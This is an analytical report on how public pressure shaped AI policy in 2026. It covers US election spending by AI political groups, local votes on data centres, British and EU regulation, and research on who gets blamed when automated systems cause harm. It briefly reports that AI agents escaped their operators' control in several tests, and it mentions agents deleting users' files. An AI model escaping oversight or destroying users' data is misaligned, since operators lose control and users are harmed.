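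Across the other races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI network supported them. Gage reports that the Democrats Public First supported won and the Republicans it supported mostly lost, with Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. Leading the Future's three losing candidates in competitive races, including Graham, were all Republicans.

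Two smaller groups that campaign against the AI industry's influence, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Their lists total 11 names because Jon Husted of Ohio is on both. Nine of the ten were Republicans, so a group that had picked Republicans in close races for reasons unrelated to AI might have done almost as well.

### The local votes on data centres

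Voters gave a much clearer verdict on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. On 3 November they voted on 41 local measures about data centres and went against development on 40. They approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.

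Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures, 46 of which went against development. Much of the difference from Bonatesta's count seems to come from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums or pauses and Bonatesta lists three moratoriums. Most of the votes weren't close. Across all 47 measures, about 73 per cent of roughly 260,000 votes were for restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier, but about 80 per cent of voters still voted to overturn the council's rezoning of the land.

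These places aren't a fair sample of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot because neighbours have organised against a proposed data centre. But national polls also show opposition. In CBS News's exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, as did 62 per cent of Republicans.

### Is this demand for alignment?

A ban on data centres in an Ohio township does not make a model follow its developer's intentions, because the company can build elsewhere and train the same model in the same way. If enough towns refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and AI might develop more slowly. Some people worried about AI would welcome that, but few voters seem to have had it in mind.

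When the polling firm TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 per cent named higher electricity bills, 15 per cent strain on the power grid, 13 per cent water use and 15 per cent harms from AI. The first three, all worries about local resources, together outnumbered worries about AI by more than three to one. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably prefers that voters worry about bills rather than about its products. But the concern about bills is real, since 76 per cent of Texas voters in a separate University of Houston poll expected a new local data centre to raise theirs.

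Stockton University's poll of New Jersey voters provides better evidence, because it compared views of data centres in different places. Voters split evenly on data centres nationally, with 40 per cent in favour and 40 per cent opposed. Opposition rose to 52 per cent for data centres in New Jersey and 65 per cent for one in the voter's own town. Someone who fears losing control of AI has no reason to care where a data centre is built, so the 25-point rise looks like ordinary opposition to living near a large industrial building.

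The only measure that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Lundry found that measures setting up procedures like this won 51 per cent on average, compared with 81 per cent for advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all. This might be a bad sign for alignment policy, which also consists largely of procedures. But the evidence is weak, because there were only five procedural measures and only 430 people voted in Harwood.

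Some evidence suggests that people object to data centres for reasons beyond cost. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. If cost were the only problem, the money should have helped, although people may have doubted they would receive it or cared more about the land. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

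In TrueDot's survey, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited the data centres themselves. A candidate could plausibly connect the grievance about not being heard to companies releasing powerful models without asking anyone, but the local votes don't show that the public already makes that connection.

### Did 56 per cent of voters care, or 1 per cent?

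Two widely quoted polls appear to disagree about how much AI affected the election. In NBC News's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI was "literally the bottom option" in its post-election survey, where 1 per cent of voters named it as what drove their vote.

Both can be true because the polls asked different questions. NBC had voters rate each issue separately, so they could call any number of them important. Most rated government corruption (90 per cent), the cost of living (89), the war in Iran (74) and immigration enforcement (73) as crucial or major. Together with the 56 per cent for AI and data centres, these add up to 382 per cent, so the average voter gave nearly four of the five issues one of those ratings. Cygnal appears to have asked which one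 issue mattered most, and most people chose an issue other than AI. A voter furious about a data centre's effect on electricity prices could reasonably have chosen the cost of living.

NBC's own polling shows the same gap. Shortly before the election, only 3 per cent of voters told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, as Reason magazine notes in an article arguing that data centres did matter. It is very unlikely that more than half the electorate became preoccupied with them in the last few days.

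A TrueDot experiment shows how much question wording alone can change poll results. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and followed up only with those who said yes. In the first half, 57 per cent reported some or a lot of influence, while in the second only 33 per cent reported any. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes it did, but not if they are first asked whether it did.

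| Poll | What voters had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centres were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half | How much data centres influenced their vote | 57% some or a lot |
| TrueDot, second half | Whether data centres influenced their vote, then how much | 33% any influence |
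| TrueDot, whole sample | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

Data centres probably had some influence on about a third of voters and were the main issue for 1 to 3 per cent. Even the lower figures don't show how many people changed their vote, since a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centres a crucial reason for voting Democratic again. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. None of these questions separated the safety of AI models from data centres or from AI in general.

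### Newsweek's defeated "boosters"

Newsweek tried to measure AI's effect on the election by looking at who lost. Before the vote, it had used voting records and public statements to rate every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). On 4 November it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters, and concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose.

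That conclusion doesn't follow. The 87 per cent is the share of losers who were boosters, but the claim is about how often boosters lost. Working that out requires the number of boosters among Republicans who won in similar seats, which Newsweek's article doesn't give.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 House Republicans defended seats of roughly the same difficulty, and that 15 lost and 45 won. The defeat of the 13 boosters could then mean three quite different things.

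| Boosters among the 45 winners | Share of boosters who lost | Share of other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 39 (87%) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 43 (96%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Newsweek's figure is the same in all three rows, but the results for boosters differ. In the top row, boosters were more than three times as likely to lose as their colleagues. Being a booster made no difference in the middle row, and sceptics did worse in the bottom row.

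The actual share of boosters among Republican winners was probably high, since Newsweek's scores put the average congressional Republican on the booster side on data centres. If so, the finding that 13 of the 15 defeated Republicans were boosters mostly reflects their party. Even a result like the top row would need more checking, because boosters may also have been closer to Trump or come from districts that were turning against the party anyway. Only two defeated Republicans were outside the booster group, so reclassifying one person would change the result considerably.

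The Senate figure has a simpler problem. Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two out of five is 40 per cent. The figure reaches 60 only if Graham is included, and Newsweek mentions her for the AI money she attracted, not for her score. Super PAC spending on a candidate doesn't show how she voted. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the two boosters Newsweek names, also wasn't a defeated senator, because she was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

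### AI or the Democratic wave?

The swing to the Democrats was too broad for AI to explain much of it. They flipped more than 40 House seats. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans hadn't gained ground in any chamber. Reason says data centres mattered, but concedes that Trump and his party were unpopular on just about everything.

Still, a small effect could have decided a few close races. Sherrod Brown beat Husted in Ohio's Senate race by about five points, after advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if 3 per cent of voters had switched from Husted to Brown over data centres, the margin would have moved by six points. Nobody has measured the true effect, but it must have been smaller, because many of the people who cared most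 about data centres were probably voting for Brown already.

Supporters of the data centre theory have other evidence. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a poll for the campaign group Climate Power in which voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. The lead is large, but in a year like this one Democrats might have led on many issues, and people don't vote separately on each. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres, but so had many other Democrats. An analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies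 or data centres. With that many candidates, some were bound to win prominent races.

Reason, however, cites an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. That may be right, but candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message. In that case, the advertisements could have helped even though the candidates who ran them did worse than average. A convincing test would compare similar candidates in similar districts who did and didn't campaign on AI, or show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters.

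### What politicians took from it

Many politicians had made up their minds before anyone voted, without waiting for a convincing test of how voters would respond. In August a Republican campaign memo reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted then sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill failed to pass. Mamo noticed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so becoming more sceptical didn't guarantee victory, but both men evidently thought it was safer.

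This is a real effect of public pressure, even if data centres changed very few votes. Its most direct result will probably be more rules about data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, had promised to halt new approvals, and PBS News expects tougher regulation in other states. Such rules could protect people from higher bills without adding limits on how companies test their models. Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a mandate for a national ban, because some places still want the investment.

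The AI political networks each interpreted the results in their own favor. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future, which still had more than $20 million, said it would stay involved for several elections and that 2028 would show who really cared. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

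If legislators agree with Altman, that could matter more for alignment than any of the individual results. Leading the Future's influence depends on legislators believing that it can end their careers, and it lost its most prominent general election race. Members of Congress voting on the frontier model rules that Public First wants now have less reason to fear Leading the Future's money, but they have no better evidence than before that voters would reward them for supporting those rules.

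## Has public pressure changed AI policy in Britain and the European Union?

British voters want rules for AI about as much as Americans do, and in 2024 they elected a government that had promised some. By early December 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier models. The European Union has the AI Act, which its legislators extended to general-purpose models in 2023, while ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI. But they later postponed other parts of the Act after companies and national governments asked for a delay.

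### Britain's promised bill

In a 2025 poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, 89 per cent of Britons supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Respondents did not have to weigh the regulator against anything else, but Britons also leaned strongly towards safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where participants had to make trade-offs.

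Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, the new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, but never introduced a bill. It later took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by mid-October.

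Britain's lack of an AI law reflects a choice by ministers, because a government with a large majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants, and Labour had a very large one. The lack of a law is weaker evidence of such a choice in the United States, where opponents have many chances to stop a bill.

After AI agents escaped their operators' control in several tests over the summer of 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered money, security guidance and a bill on cyber security. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. At Labour's conference that autumn, he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal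 to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought his copyright claim overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on unlicensed material but nothing forbids the training itself. Even if Narayan were right, his argument wouldn't cover models that companies build in America and sell in Britain.

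Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a better argument against an AI law on 6 December, when he told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed one, and that no country could pass one alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports the same argument. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. Officials worry that if Britain creates a new regulator, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, could lose its early access to American ones.

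In November, a committee of MPs had considered the institute's dependence on companies' goodwill and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment, and recommended legislation. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party.

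The EU has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the main American developers still sell there. This suggests that companies don't leave a market as soon as it regulates them. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, so Reynolds could still be right that some developers would skip Britain rather than follow its rules.

### ControlAI's campaign

In December 2024 ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, began writing to parliamentarians its staff had never met, without waiting for voters to take up the subject. Staff briefed them one by one on the risk of human extinction and asked each to call publicly for binding regulation. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation of the campaign. Ninety-three signatures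 came from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

That is roughly three signatures for every four meetings, a high rate for a small organisation, although politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are presumably more receptive than those who don't. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed anyway. The MPs who signed made up only about 7 per cent of the Commons, and they committed themselves to rather little. By signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, they called superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asked the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation". A Labour MP could sign that without asking for anything beyond the party's own manifesto.

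Mass pressure works by making politicians worry about how people will vote at the next election. ControlAI mostly worked by persuading legislators that the danger was real, though it also gives the public tools for contacting politicians, so some MPs will have heard from constituents too. Persuasion suits an issue on which few people vote, and it requires neither a large membership nor much money. But a legislator who signs and then does nothing is unlikely to lose votes over it.

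The group then drafted a bill to ban developing or using superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual members usually have little chance without government backing, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI also advised on an amendment that would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs supported it.

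The campaign has not yet produced a law. It may have helped to make superintelligence a respectable subject in Parliament, but other events may also have contributed. The business committee opened its inquiry in October after what its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), called another week of public friction over AI safety, with resignations and whistleblower testimony. The inquiry's first witnesses included former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

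Burnham's position shifted on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails", under which people would stay in control of AI, developers would be open about risks, independent experts would check their work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. Burnham wants other countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

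ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before Burnham took over, but Burnham credited other sources. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the business committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), he cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, talks with other leaders, and conversations with AI companies, some of which wanted governments to step in. In the letter, the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

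That list doesn't include voters, but this is only weak evidence that public opinion played no part, because prime ministers would generally rather be seen following expert advice than giving in to campaigners. Still, within a week Reynolds had ruled out compulsory independent testing in Britain, which leaves Burnham's guardrails dependent on other countries and on the companies.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

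The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems mainly by their use, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and explain chemistry has no single use, and its developer would have had few duties under the draft.

France suggested covering general-purpose AI models in the EU's draft AI Act in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, so the idea came before the public attention. But once ChatGPT had become the best-known AI product in the world, a law on AI that barely touched its developer would have been embarrassing and hard to explain. By June 2023 the European Parliament had added duties for the companies that make such models.

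Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits this episode well. European legislators were already negotiating a bill when the public noticed chatbots, so they only had to amend it. Members of Congress were just as interested that spring, but had no comparable bill close to passing.

The new duties nearly disappeared in late 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation, about 18 months after proposing the opposite. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI startup that had raised €105 million in June 2023. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying cost too much.

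Negotiators kept the duties in the deal they reached that December, but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks they pose to society and report serious incidents.

Public attention probably helped the duties survive, since three of the EU's largest governments wanted to remove them. But there is little sign that voters were asking for model evaluations in particular. Scientists and executives had spent much of 2023 warning in the press about extinction, and legislators may have been responding to them.

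### Who wanted the delay

The Act's duties for high-risk systems did less well. They cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and most were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month. (The same amendment banned "nudification" apps.)

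Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act in the first half of 2025. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. By November, France and Germany were also asking for a delay, and the Commission proposed one. The Trump administration had also been lobbying against the Act, according to Kraus. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's plans.

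Europeans in general hadn't asked for a delay. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84 per cent said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The statement is easy to agree with, and hardly anyone has a view on whether a company's paperwork should be due in 2026 or 2027. Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts that business will do well on this kind of question.

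The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and it is unfair to penalise a company for missing a standard that doesn't exist yet. But late standards can't explain why, in 2025, the Commission also withdrew its AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. A general wish to go easier on business explains both decisions.

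The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for alignment. The EU retreated much less on how developers build AI than on how organisations use it.

### From safety to prosperity

Governments' language changed even more than their laws. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. It ended with investment pledges of more than 100 billion euros, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the statement on AI that the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued that summer. By then, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

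Kraus gives several explanations. The Trump administration opposed foreign technology rules and threatened tariffs over some of them, governments feared falling behind China or each other, companies lobbied, and AI was becoming visibly useful and profitable. But France turned against rules for general-purpose models a year before Trump's re-election, so competition and industry pressure explain that decision better than American influence does. American influence is a more convincing explanation for 2025, when governments were also worried about tariffs and military aid.

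Public opinion doesn't explain the change well. Surveys found majorities for AI regulation in both 2022 and 2025, so voters had not moved in the same direction as their governments. Burnham's return to safety in late 2026 came after a run of incidents and expert warnings, and a change in opinion doesn't obviously account for it either. Trump was still president then, so American influence evidently doesn't stop an ally from talking about AI risk, though Reynolds's remarks suggest it still discourages legislation.

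### Fewer ways to apply pressure

British and European voters have fewer ways to influence AI policy between elections than Americans do.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a law | Any member of Congress | In practice, usually the government | In most areas, only the Commission |
| Public votes on single issues | Common in many states and towns | Rare, and national ones need Parliament's approval | None |
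| Outside money in elections | Unlimited through super PACs | Capped | Each country sets its own rules |
| Law on frontier models | In some states | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |

Party discipline makes it harder for a British campaign to win by pressuring a few legislators. In the US Senate, Marsha Blackburn could break a deal on state AI laws and remain a Republican in good standing, but Labour suspended seven of its MPs in July 2024 for voting against the government on child benefit. Backbenchers risk much less by writing critical reports and signing letters, which is mostly what they have done on AI.

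In the EU, it is hard to work out whom to blame for the delay. The Commission proposed it, and the Parliament and ministers from 27 national governments approved it. A voter who disliked it could vote against a member of the European Parliament in 2029, or against a national government in an election about other issues. A million citizens can petition the Commission to propose a law, but the Commission can refuse.

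Neither Britain nor the EU has anything like Leading the Future. Companies still got their delay in Brussels, and Britain still has no AI bill, so the industry evidently doesn't need to threaten politicians' careers to get much of what it wants. In Britain, dependence on American technology may put similar pressure on politicians. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion piece from April 2026, argues that a country so reliant on American investment shouldn't treat AI simply as a harm to resist, and that public pressure is more likely to make policy reactive than to improve it.

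In Britain and the EU, as in the United States, large polling majorities for strict AI rules have not been enough to secure them, and business has had more influence than voters over the details. But these are only two more cases, and they aren't independent of the American one, because the same companies and the same White House put pressure on all three. The EU's experience also suggests that public attention achieves most when legislators are already working on a bill. The evidence for this comes from a single law, though, and France had proposed the most important addition to it before ChatGPT was released.

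## Whom do people blame when a model misbehaves?

Public anger about AI is most useful when it is directed at someone who can prevent the next failure. But after a model misbehaves, people often blame whoever was using or supervising it. In experiments, they also tend to judge a machine less harshly than a person who did the same thing. The size of this difference varies a lot between experiments, and courts don't have to show the same leniency.

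### Many hands

Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming the whole organisation treats its careful and careless members alike.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, and later updated it for machine learning with three colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. One group chooses a model's training data, another trains it, and others decide when it is good enough to release. A different company may then adapt the model for a use its developer never tested. If a bank's model unfairly turns down loan applicants, the mistake could lie in the training data, the adaptation or the decision to use a general-purpose model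 for loans.

Nissenbaum also warned that people treat software bugs as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good model makes some errors. If a model for spotting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, its developer can call any missed cancer an expected error, even if the cause was careless work, such as training the model on patients unlike those it would be used on. A single patient can't check this excuse, because doing so requires comparing error rates over many cases.

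*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that when many people contribute to a harm, each has less of an excuse than people think. One excuse it rejects is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". AI developers often say something similar about building more powerful models. But if the excuse works for one company, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible for something they all did. A company may still have a good reason to keep building the models if it would do so more safely than its rivals, but it should then expect people to ask whether it does.

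### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results if it behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so no manual can describe it fully.

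One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Learning by trial and error requires errors, so the wait isn't a defect in the usual sense. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes no one is responsible.

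This overlooks developers' decision to sell systems they can't fully predict, and people can fault them for it. Thompson holds that ignorance doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that a kind of mistake was probable, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular one. A developer can know that some agent will delete somebody's files without knowing whose, and it can make the agent keep a copy.

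Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, writing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though there may have been no safer system to sell. The lack of a safer system is a weak defence for a frontier model's developer, who can still test the model for longer, limit what it can access or release it to fewer people.

Some of the gap remains, because a developer might take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that does harm in a way nobody anticipated. Blaming anyone would then be unfair, but the victim would still need help. Insurance and strict liability can both compensate the victim even if nobody is at fault. Santoni de Sio (2021) treats the lack of a culpable person as only one of several gaps. Another is that citizens may be unable to get an explanation of a decision that a public body made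 with AI, and compensation wouldn't give them one.

### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who protects the technology by taking the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, early headlines blamed human error. The operators had shut off emergency pumps, but their control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water, and managers had put off dealing with a clogged pipe for weeks. Elish points out that "human error" in such headlines generally means the operator's error, not the designer's.

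On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its official investigation, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to do it. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

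Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver, Vasquez. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, while Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer said Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

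The safety board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Yet the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported.

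Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Elish cites decades of research showing that people pay less attention as a machine does more of the work, and are poor at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Uber lost money and had to stop testing in Arizona, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the death.

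People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* attributed them to a "Computer Mistake". The machine had indicated that it had delivered no dose, so its operators couldn't see the fault. The public also learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that people are most likely to blame the operator straight after a sudden, well-publicised accident, and when the operator seems to have had a chance to stop it.

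An AI agent that asks its user to approve each step makes the user this kind of operator. If it asks two hundred times a day, most users will stop reading the requests, but the developer can still cite their approval. An essay on AIhub adds that people around an AI system also correct many of its errors before those errors do harm, and that the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

### Experiments on blame

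Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the most important cases, the car had a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a person or a machine. People rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. In the first study, which had 786 participants, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating.

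When both drivers made mistakes, as in Tempe, people in each of the first two studies blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. Having a human in the car seems to reduce the blame placed on the machine. A machine acting as main driver scored 68 when its backup was also a machine, but 57 for the same mistake when the backup was a person. The researchers combined ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer, so these figures can't show how much the company itself benefits.

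Awad and Levine worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggest that federal rules should set the safety standards instead. Their largest study gives less reason to worry, because the gap among its 2,000 participants was only 2.6 points, which is probably real but too small to decide many verdicts. The participants also read only a short story, whereas jurors hear days of evidence about who could have done what.

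Other experiments measure outrage instead of blame. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told people about a technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that a personnel specialist had given women lower ratings, and the other half read that an algorithm had. Among 770 Americans, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

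The researchers first tested about 240 people, found no clear difference and then recruited more, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. But a similar study of 1,503 people in Britain also found a gap of 0.26 standard deviations. The British figure is probably the better guide to the general public, because that sample resembled the population more closely.

People were less outraged by the algorithm mainly because they thought it less prejudiced. The gap disappeared when they read that its programmers worked for a company that underpaid women and was hostile to them. So people will judge an algorithm by its makers when they know something about them, but with most AI systems they don't know anything about the makers.

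In another of these studies, 225 men judged whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Their average agreement that it was liable was 67 out of 100 when a person had rated the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. The men may have been right to draw this distinction, because an algorithm that learned from biased records is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than a manager who marks women down. American law also allows some claims over unequal results without proof of intent, and asking about those would have better tested whether people excuse companies when an algorithm discriminates.

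When people do react against an AI system, they may also turn against systems that had nothing to do with the failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about government services. After hearing that one algorithm had made a mistake, such as miscalculating somebody's benefits, people lowered their expectations of another algorithm. Their expectations of an official fell less after they heard about another official's mistake. The paper attributes this difference to people seeing algorithms as much more alike than humans are.

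Evidence on chatbots is more mixed. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) described an assistant that behaved immorally and asked people what they thought of it and of others like it. In their first experiment, with 720 people, an immoral chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbots about as much as an immoral human assistant damaged that of human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and people thought worse of other AIs after an AI misbehaved but not of other humans after a human did.

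If blame does spread this way, a careful developer suffers for a careless rival's failures, while the rival escapes some of the consequences. That reduces the commercial reward for making models safe and gives careful companies a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

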